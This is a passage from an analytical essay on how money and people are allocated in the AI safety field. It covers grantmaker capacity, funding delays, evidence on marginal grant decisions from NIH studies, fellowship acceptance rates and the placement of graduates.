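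Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a small fund on Manifund, doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. He assumed that about 1,400 people work in AI safety and that there are 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten people each. He argued that a grantmaker can surely handle more than three grants, especially when many are renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the ratio left out people who could enter the field if funded. Finding those people takes far longer than approving a renewal.

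The reply is about how grantmakers use their time. Coefficient has shifted staff towards what it calls active grantmaking, in which they identify a missing project, search for a founder and help to set it up. It closed an open call for proposals to make room for this, so the queue that Hazell described results partly from how Coefficient chose to use its staff's time. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, pointed out that the case for more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works, and said he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it. A few successes such as MATS are not enough to justify that confidence.

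### Alexander's question and Muehlhauser's answers

In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, asked how a shortage of grantmakers could force Coefficient to leave money unspent if good organisations could use it. As a quick proof of concept, he named five that he thought could each absorb another $10m: METR; MATS; Palisade and Apollo, which both study dangerous behaviour in AI models; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

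Alexander then said he couldn't see how SFF could be useful and Coefficient desperate for grantmakers while these organisations still lacked money. SFF hires people part-time for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organisations like these that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, it is easy, and Coefficient should be able to do it too. If it is too hard to do well, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

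Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might have a funding gap. It might want less of its money to come from Coefficient, and money from other sources is scarcer. Its extra work might do some good but fall below Coefficient's funding bar. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months. It might be in the queue for a renewal or expansion. He added that Coefficient might already have approved a large grant that Alexander hadn't heard about.

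He guessed that many of SFF's grants went to organisations in the first four situations. In some other cases, he knew something unfavourable and wondered whether a grantmaker with more time would have made the same decision. He also said that most of his team's new staff time would go into strategy and active grantmaking, whereas SFF, as far as he knew, nearly always responds to applications. This is a reasonable way out of the dilemma, because choosing among existing applicants can be both useful and fairly easy, while the work Coefficient wants staff for is harder.

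Alexander's question also has a weakness. He said the five organisations could spend the money in ways Coefficient would consider net positive, which is a much lower standard than clearing its funding bar. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year. In SFF's 2025 simulation, METR got less than a tenth of the extra $15m, so even a sympathetic panel didn't think METR should get the next $10m.

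But Muehlhauser's second answer is hard to reconcile with his recruiting argument. If money would otherwise go unspent for a year, a project falls below the right funding bar only if the money will do more good later. His answers therefore have different implications for misallocation.

| Muehlhauser's answer | Implication if true | Evidence that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation wants other donors | Coefficient can't close the gap, though others could | The largest share the organisation will accept from one donor |
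| The extra work is below the bar | No misallocation by Coefficient's estimates | Scores for that work and for Coefficient's weakest recent grants |
| The need is recent | A delay until the next review | Dates when the organisation reported the need and received a decision |
| The organisation is in the queue | A delay caused by lack of staff time | Dates of application, first review and decision |
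| News of a grant hasn't spread | No gap | Dates of approval and payment |

According to Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient will give about $850m in 2026, compared with about $157m in 2025, although two of them have no figure for 2025. If organisations that wanted more independent money still report the same gaps in 2027, the answer about donors will look much less convincing.

### What the published dates show

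Coefficient doesn't publish the dates that would show how long proposals wait for a decision. Its open calls for training programmes and events promise decisions within three months, but Hazell describes proposals that took longer than they should have, and the promise doesn't show how often that happens.

Manifund records some dates for other funders. Applications to SFF's main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations 161 days later, on 30 September. Its chief executive acknowledged that the process had delayed decisions. Most applicants had some money in the meantime, since over 95% of applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had also received one of its faster grants. Schmidt Sciences closed two calls for AI safety research in May and planned to decide over the summer, but had announced no winners by 1 November.

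An announcement can come long after a decision, and a payment can come long after both. Lightcone Commons had published no results by 1 November, but one applicant had already said it was getting $275,000. At the OpenAI Foundation, press reports in September put approved grant agreements at over $750m across all programmes and payments at nearly $200m. Counting only payments would make several hundred million dollars look idle, when almost all of it had already been approved for grants. A fair test needs the decision, announcement and payment dates for each application, including the unsuccessful ones, and should exclude time when the funder was waiting for the applicant.

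### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a dollar spent today does v units of good. If the funder keeps it for a year, it grows at interest rate r, and each dollar then does w units of good if money can still affect how AI turns out, which has probability p. Keeping the money is better when p(1 + r)w is greater than v.

If next year's projects are as good as today's and interest is 5%, a dollar held for a year is worth 1.05p of a dollar spent now. If p is 95%, that is 0.9975, so a grantmaker who grants $30m a year earlier adds the equivalent of $75,000 in grants, which is probably less than their salary. If p is 70%, the held dollar is worth 0.735, and the same grantmaker adds about $8m. Leaving $30m unspent for a year therefore loses only part of its value, and how much depends heavily on how soon one expects transformative AI. The loss is larger if the queue never clears, because each dollar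 delayed this year then delays another next year.

The case for waiting depends on w. At a p of 70%, next year's projects must be at least 36% better to justify a year's delay. Active grantmaking might achieve that by creating new organisations, and more careful checking might also raise the value of the eventual grants. 80,000 Hours warns of adverse selection, meaning that other funders may have had good reason to pass over a proposal that is still unfunded, and grants can do harm as well as fail. The FTX collapse showed that a reserve is valuable too. Organisations that grow on one year's money are in trouble if the next year's doesn't arrive, and much of the expected new money is in the shares of a single AI company.

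Other considerations lower w. If large donations arrive in 2027 and 2028, they will fund the best remaining projects, leaving weaker ones for any dollar held until then. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, made this argument about his own donations in December 2025. Coefficient's chief executive seems to accept a version of it, since he said in July that the organisation wants to spend faster in response to the expected wealth. New organisations also need time to hire and learn, so a project that starts a year late may not be ready when it is needed, and some projects never start. A Coefficient grantmaker told 80,000 Hours about two researchers leaving a major AI lab who had other job offers and would probably have taken them if the grant had come more slowly.

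Funders who expect slow progress in AI can easily defend a large reserve. Coefficient has a weaker defence, because Muehlhauser supported his appeal by noting that many AI company employees expect full automation of AI research within a year or two. He also presented the idle year as a loss that more staff would prevent. By Coefficient's own standard, then, part of the delay in spring 2026 was a loss.

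### Whether anyone could have spent it faster

A harmful delay is misallocation only if there was a feasible way to avoid it. If good grantmakers can't be found, their scarcity is a constraint like the transport costs in Klenow's definition. But there were alternatives to hiring more of them. Buhl, a commenter with some experience of incubating projects, asked why Coefficient didn't investigate each grant less thoroughly instead. Hazell answered in June that, as far as he could tell, funders across the field were already demanding less rigour than a year before. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also describes a project the funder ran that spring to speed up its grantmaking.

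Funders could also delegate to part-time grantmakers. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of a few good opportunities that the professional has never heard of. Manifund earns its income from part-time grantmakers, but the outgoing LTFF manager also preferred them, for a related reason. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager doubted that evaluators' hours were the main obstacle to spending billions well. The manager thought the ability to notice promising ideas that others had overlooked was more important, and that people who spend most of their time running organisations or doing research may be better at this than full-time grantmakers.

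Funders delegated some grantmaking within months of the exchange, when BlueDot took over Coefficient's career grants and Moskovitz gave through SFF's recommenders. Since these routes were available by the autumn, funders could probably have avoided at least part of the spring backlog. The routes also have limits, as SFF's recommenders work part-time and their applicants waited 161 days.

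## Are rejected grants as good as the ones that get funded?

Clearing a backlog faster helps little if the proposals in it are poor. Critics of AI safety funders usually assume that many of them are good. They point to a rejected project that later did well, or one that looks better than a project the same funder supported.

Only rejections near a funder's bar can answer this question. A slightly larger budget or a small ranking error changes which marginal proposals get funded, whereas the best proposals get money under almost any policy and hopeless ones never do. Most comparisons, however, compare a rejected project with a funder's typical grant. Suppose funders A and B each make five grants of $2m, and we know how much good every proposal would do per $1m.

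| Proposal ($2m each) | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| First grant | 100 | 30 |
| Second grant | 60 | 28 |
| Third grant | 20 | 26 |
| Fourth grant | 12 | 24 |
| Last grant | 8 | 22 |
| Average of the five grants | 40 | 26 |
| Best rejected proposal | 7 | 20 |

Another $2m from a donor would do 40 units of good at funder B but only 14 at funder A, even though A has the higher average (40, against 26 for B). Moving $2m from A's last grant to B's best rejected proposal would gain 24 units. That proposal is below both funders' averages, but it is better than two of the five grants A made.

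B's best rejected proposal is also nearly as good as B's own last grant (20 against 22), as you would expect from any funder with many good applicants. It would be much stronger evidence of misallocation if the proposals a funder narrowly rejected were clearly better than those it narrowly funded, or if they were better than another funder's last grants, as B's are here.

A rejected project that becomes famous is also weak evidence of misallocation. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the LTFF paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies about 550 rejections. If each rejected project had a 1% chance of becoming outstanding, five or six would have done so even if the LTFF's managers had judged every application as well as anyone could.

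### What funders have disclosed

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has said more than most funders about its marginal grants. Its managers published posts on the subject in August and November 2023, and later a third, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes nine grants they had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months, with details changed to protect the applicants. The amounts run from $6,000 to $175,000 and total $566,000. The smallest grant was for someone with a full-time job in industry to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. A $25,000 grant would let an expert in international law finish a book on AI governance, and a $50,000 grant would pay for a year of community building in Southeast Asia. The largest was for three years of a PhD on predicting how AI systems behave.

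Most of these applicants had published research or built up an organisation, so the LTFF's near misses were evidently serious candidates. But the managers didn't say which of the nine they had funded, so readers can't check whether the accepted projects were better than the rejected ones. One reader complained about this in the comments. The managers, who were raising money at the time, said that extra donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. If they were right, small errors in the LTFF's ranking near the bar do little harm, because the projects it mixed up would be about equally good.

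The grantmaking.ai round of July 2026 is better documented. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for reducing existential risk from AI, and Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Marcus Abramovitch judged the applications. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), 581 people and projects applied. The organisers screened out 143, the reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received a total of $1m, an average of about $30,300 each. If all 33 were endorsed, 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.76m more.

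The round therefore ran out of money with many endorsed projects still unfunded. That would be strong evidence of a funding gap if reviewers endorsed only projects better than those other funders were supporting at the time, but the counts don't show how strongly reviewers felt about each project or what they compared it with. A reviewer who knows the budget is small can endorse generously without consequence.

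The organisers published a retrospective on 14 August. Manifund's summary of it mentions "many ideas for the future" and plans that will take time to finalise, but no follow-up of the endorsed projects that missed out. Some of those projects may have found funding since, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai. The rules require grantees to post quarterly public updates and report other funding they receive during the round, but require nothing of unfunded applicants. Unless somebody contacts the 58 endorsed projects that missed out, the organisers will have nothing to compare the 33 winners with.

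Funders also reject projects that they rate well above their bar. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) announced 42 grants from 654 applications to a programme that isn't limited to AI safety. Its reasons for rejecting good ideas included conflicts of interest and a lack of time to evaluate them in enough depth. At SFF, the company that runs the process held back some applications that evaluators had recommended. Manifund reports that SFF also asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals in 2026. Projects rejected on such grounds could be as good as the funded ones by the evaluators' own scores. They would make a useful comparison group but not a representative one, since projects that divide opinion differ from those that nobody objects to.

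### The outcome test and regression discontinuity

Economists have two established ways to study marginal decisions. One is the outcome test, which Gary Becker proposed for discrimination in lending. If a bank demands more from black applicants than from white ones, the black borrowers who only just qualified should default less often than their white counterparts.

To apply the test to grants, a researcher first picks two groups that might face different bars, such as academics and independent researchers, or the applicants to two funders. The researcher then uses funding records to find the grants in each group that barely qualified, measures the same outcome for all of them after a fixed period, and compares the two groups' average outcomes per dollar granted. If the barely qualifying grants to academics produced three useful results per $1m and those to independents produced six, the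 funder had set a higher bar for independents, and shifting some money towards them would have produced more useful results.

The outcome test is fairly easy to run because it needs no information about rejected applicants. Its main weakness is that it counts results grantees would have produced without the money. If the independents in this example would have produced five of their six results anyway, their funding added only one, and funding for the academics might have added more.

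Regression discontinuity deals with that weakness by comparing funded and rejected applicants on either side of a cutoff. Reviewers score every application, and the budget then sets a cutoff, say 70 out of 100, which nobody chose with a particular applicant in mind. An application with 71 is probably almost the same as one with 69, except that only the first gets funded. Some years later the researcher collects outcomes for everyone and fits one line relating scores to outcomes for applicants above the cutoff and another for those below it. The gap between the two lines at 70 is the estimated effect of funding on a marginal applicant.

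Funders rarely follow their scores exactly. If the chance of funding rises from 20% just below the cutoff to 80% just above it, the researcher divides the gap in outcomes between the two groups by the 60-point rise, so a gap of 0.6 papers means that a grant adds one paper. The researcher must also check that reviewers didn't raise the scores of applicants they favoured to get them above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, one sign would be many applications scoring 70 and hardly any scoring 69. Another would be a sudden jump at the cutoff in something the grant couldn't have changed, such as the number of papers applicants had published before they applied.

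A large effect at the cutoff means the funder is rejecting applicants for whom a grant would make a real difference. An effect near zero means either that grants just above the cutoff achieve little or that rejected applicants manage without them. To find misallocation, a researcher would apply the equal-margins rule and compare the effect per dollar at two funders' cutoffs.

### Evidence from science funding

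Economists have studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) closely because it scores its grant applications and keeps the scores. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, 2011) used all applications, funded and rejected, for the NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. It found that a grant worth about $1.7m led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

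Their explanation is that rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Suppose the NIH rejects a project and a private foundation funds it instead. A study of NIH applicants will find that the rejection did no harm. But the foundation's next-best project loses the money it would have received, and that loss doesn't appear in the study because the project never applied to the NIH. Regression discontinuity can therefore underestimate how much good a grant does for a whole field, especially if applicants try several funders.

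In a companion paper on postdoctoral fellowships, Jacob and Lefgren again found about one extra publication in five years, but this was a 20% increase for these younger scientists. This result fits the idea that money matters more to people with fewer alternatives, which is also the LTFF's argument for funding newcomers.

In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether review scores predict results, using more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. Among these funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The pattern held after they controlled for the applicant's publication record, past grants and institution, so reviewers were evidently judging more than reputation.

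That result supports peer review across the full range of scores, but a funder's hardest decisions fall in a narrow part of that range. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data using only the grants that had scored in the best 20%. They found that the scores did a poor job of separating productive projects from unproductive ones. Both findings can be true, because reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones and still do little better than guessing among the good ones.

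*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) compared young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by more than 10%, but those who stayed later outperformed the narrow winners. Some of this advantage is selection, since the people who left may have been weaker, though the authors argue that selection doesn't explain all of it. For a funder, the departures are the more worrying result, because the people who left had scored almost as well as the winners.

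The NIH findings don't carry over directly to AI safety, because the NIH funds established laboratories with other sources of income and has decades of applications and a rough common measure of output. But they give a reason to expect that AI safety funders also rank applications poorly near the funding cutoff, since these funders usually have less time per application and no long record to learn from. Mowshowitz says that lack of time forced him to rely heavily on heuristics as an SFF recommender.

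### How many cases a study would need

Suppose 10% of rejected projects succeed and 20% of funded ones do, by some agreed definition of success. A researcher who could compare marginal cases directly would need about 200 funded and 200 rejected projects to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Regression discontinuity needs roughly three times as many, because it must separate the jump at the cutoff from the general tendency of better-scored projects to do better. But it can use applications further from the cutoff, as long as the fitted lines describe them well.

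| Success rate if rejected | Success rate if funded | Marginal cases for a direct comparison | Scored applications for regression discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 400 | 1,200 |
| 15% | 20% | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 2% | 4% | 2,300 | 6,800 |

The second row assumes that half of the rejected projects find money elsewhere. The success rate of the rejected group then rises to 15%, the visible difference halves, and the study needs more than four times as many cases. This assumption is probably closer to reality, since Lightcone Commons imports live applications from the LTFF and Manifund as well as from grantmaking.ai.

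The third row applies to funders who back long shots. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore or act on with outsized effects. Doubling the number of such successes would double the portfolio's value, but it would take thousands of applications to detect the difference.

Figures from Bergal and colleagues imply that the LTFF, at its busiest, fully considered about 490 applications a year, not counting those it rejected at first glance. At that rate, it might have reached the first row's 1,200 applications in about two and a half years if its managers had scored every application and tracked the people they rejected. Reaching the second row's number would have taken eleven years.

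An outcome test between two funders is no easier. Detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 marginal grants from each funder. Coefficient Giving's two main funds for this work list 232 grants for 2025. If a tenth of those were marginal, collecting 200 would take nearly nine years at that pace. SFF made 88 grants in 2025 and 115 in its main 2026 round, so it would need about twenty years if the same share were marginal.

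The grantmaking.ai round is far too small to answer the question alone. With 33 funded projects and 58 endorsed but unfunded ones, funding would have to raise the success rate from 10% to about 36% for a study to reliably detect the effect. Following up the 58 unfunded projects is still worthwhile, because it would cost little and the results could be pooled with those from similar rounds. BlueDot has made more than enough grants for such a study, but most are small Rapid Grants, whose effect would be hard to detect.

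Sample size would matter less if funders kept and shared better records. No large AI safety funder publishes scores for the applications it rejects. Scoring is not hard, and a general grants programme described in *Effective Altruism Grants project update* rejected 413 of its 722 applicants at the first stage and ranked the other 309 by a weighted score. SFF's valuations would be harder to use because its process has no single cutoff. Privacy also limits what funders can publish. Of the LTFF's 327 grantees, 52 asked it not to publish reports on their grants.

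Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as success. One funder may see a paper as progress while another sees it as help for AI companies. With that kind of disagreement, no number of cases would settle which funder's last grants were better.

### Judging old grants

Formal studies are out of reach, so some people have instead checked how old grants turned out. For *2018-2019 Long Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?*, Nuño Sempere (2021) searched for public information on 23 grants worth about $804,000 in total. He judged that six had done better than expected, five about as well as expected and six worse. He found too little information to judge the other six, which had received over a third of the money. Eleven reasonable results out of 17 is a respectable record for speculative grants to individuals. But Sempere looked only at funded projects, so his review can't show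 whether the projects the fund rejected would have done as well.

Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* looks back at grants by its regrantors, including those that launched Timaeus. Evan Hubinger, one of the donors, had already mentored Timaeus's leader, Jesse Hoogland, at MATS, and the review treats such private knowledge as the main advantage of regranting. It counts the Timaeus funding as a success if the work established whether the research agenda was viable, even without important results. That standard is sensible for a first grant but easy to meet, because clearly showing that the agenda was not viable would also have met it.

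Follow-on funding is a more popular measure because anyone can look it up. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a Manifund regrantor takes some confidence from having been the first donor to nearly all of his projects, most of which later received significant money from others. He notes that the exception, the media outlet ChinaTalk, received the largest share of his budget.

Later funding is some evidence of a project's quality, because later funders may know a lot about the project by then, but an early grant can also attract money by itself. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied young Dutch scientists close to the cutoff for an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers. The paper found no sign that the gap arose because the first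 grant had led to better work. Part of it arose because losers applied for funding less often. If AI safety funders behave similarly, a funder that picked at random among near-equal applicants would later find that those it funded had raised more money than those it rejected, and might conclude that it had chosen well.

In *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen tried to value results directly by putting dollar values on a set of finished forecasting projects, a narrow field that he knew well. He thought someone could persuade him to double or halve any of the values, though he was more confident about their order. He also noticed that the money and hours spent on a project influenced his estimates more than its results did. An evaluator with that habit will find that most grants were worth roughly what the funder paid, whatever they accomplished.

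If Chen's estimates could be off by a factor of two either way, a project valued at $30,000 and another valued at $60,000 could be worth the same, or the second could be worth eight times the first. AI safety is harder to judge than forecasting. Even a project with a clear public result can be hard to evaluate. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes voting reform in Seattle, where voters narrowly approved an alternative proposed by the city council. It concludes that it is hard to guess whether the new system will be better than the old one, or even which measurements would show it.

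The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, attempted a full cost-effectiveness model in *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs* (2023). It estimated how many "quality-adjusted research years" various training programmes and workshops add, adjusting for the researchers' ability and their work's relevance to safety. These estimates allow comparisons between programmes that produce researchers. Comparing one of these programmes with a policy campaign would also require an estimate of how much a research year reduces the risk from AI, as would comparing two research agendas whose proponents disagree about which work is relevant. Global health evaluators avoid this problem because they can count malaria deaths and see whether the number falls.

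Evaluators have also found few funders ready to be studied. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assesses grantmakers instead of individual projects. Since 2023 its fund for catastrophic risks had relied on the LTFF and a Longview fund, both of which are now closing. In 2026 it approached eight possible replacements, and only a nuclear weapons policy fund was available and ready. Giving What We Can won't apply its old assessment of the LTFF to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because the team and scope have changed. The new fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, when it should have a record to examine. According to Manifund, it had not made any of its grants public as of 1 November 2026.

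## Are strong applicants and fellowship graduates left without positions?

Evidence of misallocated talent should be easier to gather than evidence of misallocated grants, because researchers can find out what rejected applicants did next, while rejected projects usually disappear. But hardly anyone has gathered it, and most complaints still rely on acceptance rates.

People who make these complaints tend to mix up three groups. Rejected applicants are all the people a fellowship turned down, for whatever reason. Waitlisted applicants are those it judged good enough but had no place for. Unplaced graduates completed a fellowship and then found no position in the field. The field loses almost nothing when a fellowship turns down an unsuitable applicant, but an unplaced graduate has already taken up months of a mentor's time.

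### Rejected applicants

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Many other fellowships accept fewer than 3%. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% and gives a range of 1 to 5% for programmes like its own. These rates depend partly on who counts as an applicant. MATS's 4.3% becomes about 7% without the people who never finished applying.

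Acceptance rates also depend on how many fellowships each person applies to. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 300 places, 30 at each of ten fellowships. If everyone applies to all ten, each fellowship receives 1,000 applications and accepts 3%. If everyone applies to only two, each fellowship receives about 200 and accepts 15%. In both cases, 700 people don't get a place.

People apply widely because a second application takes much less work than the first. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant to several fellowships logged 22 hours on the MATS application alone, including four on its general form. The applicant recommends filling in that form carefully because most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be reused.

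Rejected applicants lose those hours even if every rejection is correct. If everyone who applied to MATS's summer 2026 cohort spent four hours on the general form, and everyone who went on to apply to particular mentors spent the full 22 hours, the people who received no offer would have spent about 20,500 hours, or ten working years, on applications to one cohort. The twelve-week places they competed for add up to about 30 working years. This estimate relies on one person's log, which is weak evidence, and MATS has changed its process since.

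Some applicants are also unsuited to the work. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows how the applicant pool for the summer 2026 cohort narrowed. A MATS stream is a mentor or group of mentors with their own research topic.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
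| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |
| Waitlisted | 63 | 2.9% |

A language model first screened out only 212 applicants, who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. MATS then cut 1,187 more by composite score to reduce the pool to a size that the streams could review. Most rejected applicants therefore missed a shortlist rather than being judged unsuitable. The number of good researchers lost in the second cut depends on how well the scores predict performance.

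A low acceptance rate is thus weak evidence of misallocation. A popular fellowship with a sensible selection process would have one too.

### Waitlisted applicants

MATS waitlisted 63 people, all of whom had been reviewed and ranked by at least one stream. That was one person for every two offers, so MATS could have made the cohort 50% larger by taking only applicants whom a mentor had ranked.

The figure of 63 could be too high as a count of lost fellows. MATS (2026) did the analysis on 10 May, before the cohort began in June, so some people may have later come off the waitlist or gone to another programme. A mentor may also rank someone only as a reserve. But the figure could miss other applicants who were good enough, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank the tenth-best candidate. Another 330 applicants reached a work test or interview but got no further.

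Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget, so 63 more fellows would have cost about $1.7m plus housing, meals, travel and staff. Even if those extras doubled the cost, the total would be about 0.2% of the $1.85bn that Manifund expects funders to spend in 2026.

Mentors are harder to find, although this is partly MATS's choice. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme. It could have offered more places by accepting mentors it rated less highly. If waitlisted applicants would have achieved little with weaker mentors, MATS was right not to expand the cohort.

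Meanwhile, several other fellowships reportedly fill fewer places than they have. Waitlisted people at one programme and empty places at another would be fairly strong evidence of misallocation, because the empty places could be filled without displacing anyone. But the empty places may be in policy while the waitlisted people do technical research, or they may require a visa or start date that doesn't suit those people. The programmes with empty places may also have higher standards than MATS. No fellowship appears to have published how many places it left empty or why, so it is unknown how many waitlisted applicants could have taken one.

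Programmes could find out whether strong applicants are left without positions by offering their empty places to people on each other's waitlists and recording how many they accept. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which examines rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, proposes direct hand-offs of this kind. Its author doubts that organisations would trust each other's judgement enough, or have the staff time. Many of them currently send the same letter to applicants who narrowly missed a place and to hopeless ones. But ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter, and Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

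### Where graduates go

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found roughly the same share using 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS.

The LinkedIn data probably overstate how many alumni stay in the field. The author estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who leave AI safety have less reason to keep listing a fellowship in it. If 80% of the visible alumni work in the field but only 50% of the others do (the 50% is made up for illustration), the overall rate is 60 to 65%. The author produced the 80% figure quickly, using AI tools and subjective judgement about what counts as safety work, and describes it as directional.

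That judgement affects the result a good deal. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these make 78%, close to the usual figure, but an independent researcher may have a two-year grant or be living on savings while looking for a job. In the same survey, 39% of alumni said they would benefit from job recommendations.

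People who go from one fellowship to another are also hard to classify. Among the 647 profiles, 72 people (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 6.9% for MATS alumni and 20.2% for alumni of ERA, a research fellowship. They may have been unable to find jobs, but a commenter compared them to students who do several internships before graduating, which suggests that repeat fellowships can be a normal part of training rather than waste.

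A newer MATS survey gives higher numbers that are harder to believe. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni responded. A table covering 106 of them shows between 83% and 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, while the accompanying summary gives 50 to 80% or more at safety nonprofits or companies. Across all cohorts in the table, about 95% of respondents were at a safety organisation and 81% at a frontier AI company, so at least three quarters must have been counted as both. The columns clearly don't divide people by employer, perhaps because some company safety teams were counted as safety organisations.

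MATS warns that respondents were volunteers, skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. A third of the people in the table came from the two latest cohorts, which appear to have finished around the time of the survey. MATS offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months and has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one, so some of those counted as working in safety may still have been funded by MATS.

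Even a perfect placement rate wouldn't show how much a fellowship helped, because that requires a comparison with similar applicants who were rejected. If 80% of fellows work in AI safety and 75% of those applicants do too, the fellowship added 5 percentage points. If only 30% of them do, it added 50, and the field lost many potential workers by turning them away. None of the surveys includes anyone a fellowship rejected.

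### Fellows and vacancies

People who run talent programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is more than Marcus Abramovitch's disputed figure of 1,400 people for the whole field. If a fifth of the fellows don't stay in the field, that would be 400 to 500 people in a year, some of them leaving by choice.

Nobody has a matching count of openings. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month on its job board in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, or about 1,260 that year. In the three years to March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, and employers asked for research skills in 43% of them. That is about 520 research postings a year, or one for every four or five fellows expected in 2026.

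The ratio is a poor estimate of how many fellows will go without work. One posting can cover several hires, and employers fill many jobs without advertising. Some fellows return to a degree, and those who do two fellowships are counted twice. But fellows also compete for these postings with people already in the field and with outsiders, and many of the jobs need more experience than a new graduate has.

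Experience requirements seem to be a large part of the problem. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising through public feeds on 17 June. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. By contrast, 80,000 Hours found that most of its postings up to early 2025 were for people with one to nine years of experience, with fewer for beginners or senior people.

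Part of the difference may come from counting vacancies on one day instead of over a year. Suppose employers fill 30 junior jobs a year, each open for one month, and 10 senior jobs, each open for six months. On an average day, 2.5 junior jobs and 5 senior ones are open, so two thirds of the vacancies are senior although three quarters of the hires are junior. A one-day count therefore overstates the share of jobs that are hard to fill. According to both sources, though, entry-level jobs are scarce.

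Vacancies and unplaced people can easily coexist in this field. A fellow who has spent three months studying the internals of language models can't fill a vacancy for a head of operations, and only about 300 of 2026's fellows were expected to come from programmes for non-research work. Organisations report that such vacancies attract hundreds of applications but often no more than five people who meet the core requirements, and funders report much the same about hiring grantmakers. Policy jobs may require living in Washington or Brussels, or a particular citizenship. These mismatches are misallocation only if somebody could have trained or recruited people differently. The Generator Residency, a new programme for generalists, tried to do so in summer 2026.

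Some vacancies persist because employers and candidates don't find each other. 80,000 Hours, one of the field's main recruiters, says that roughly half of the people eventually hired for roles where it ran a search for the employer were never in its database. It probably also misses good candidates who don't get hired.

### The shortage of supervisors

Employers also say they turn down good juniors because they have too few senior researchers to supervise them. MATS heard this in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality falls, so organisations choose people who need little supervision even when they have money to hire more.

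Suppose a senior researcher working alone produces 10 units of research, and a supervised junior produces 4. Supervising one junior reduces the senior researcher's own output by 1 unit, a second by another 2, a third by another 3, a fourth by another 4 and a fifth by another 5. The first three juniors therefore raise total output by 3, 2 and 1 units, the fourth leaves it unchanged and the fifth lowers it. An organisation with five senior researchers should stop hiring at 15 or 20 juniors, even if a hundred excellent ones apply. A sixth senior researcher would add 16 units, counting the three juniors they could supervise.

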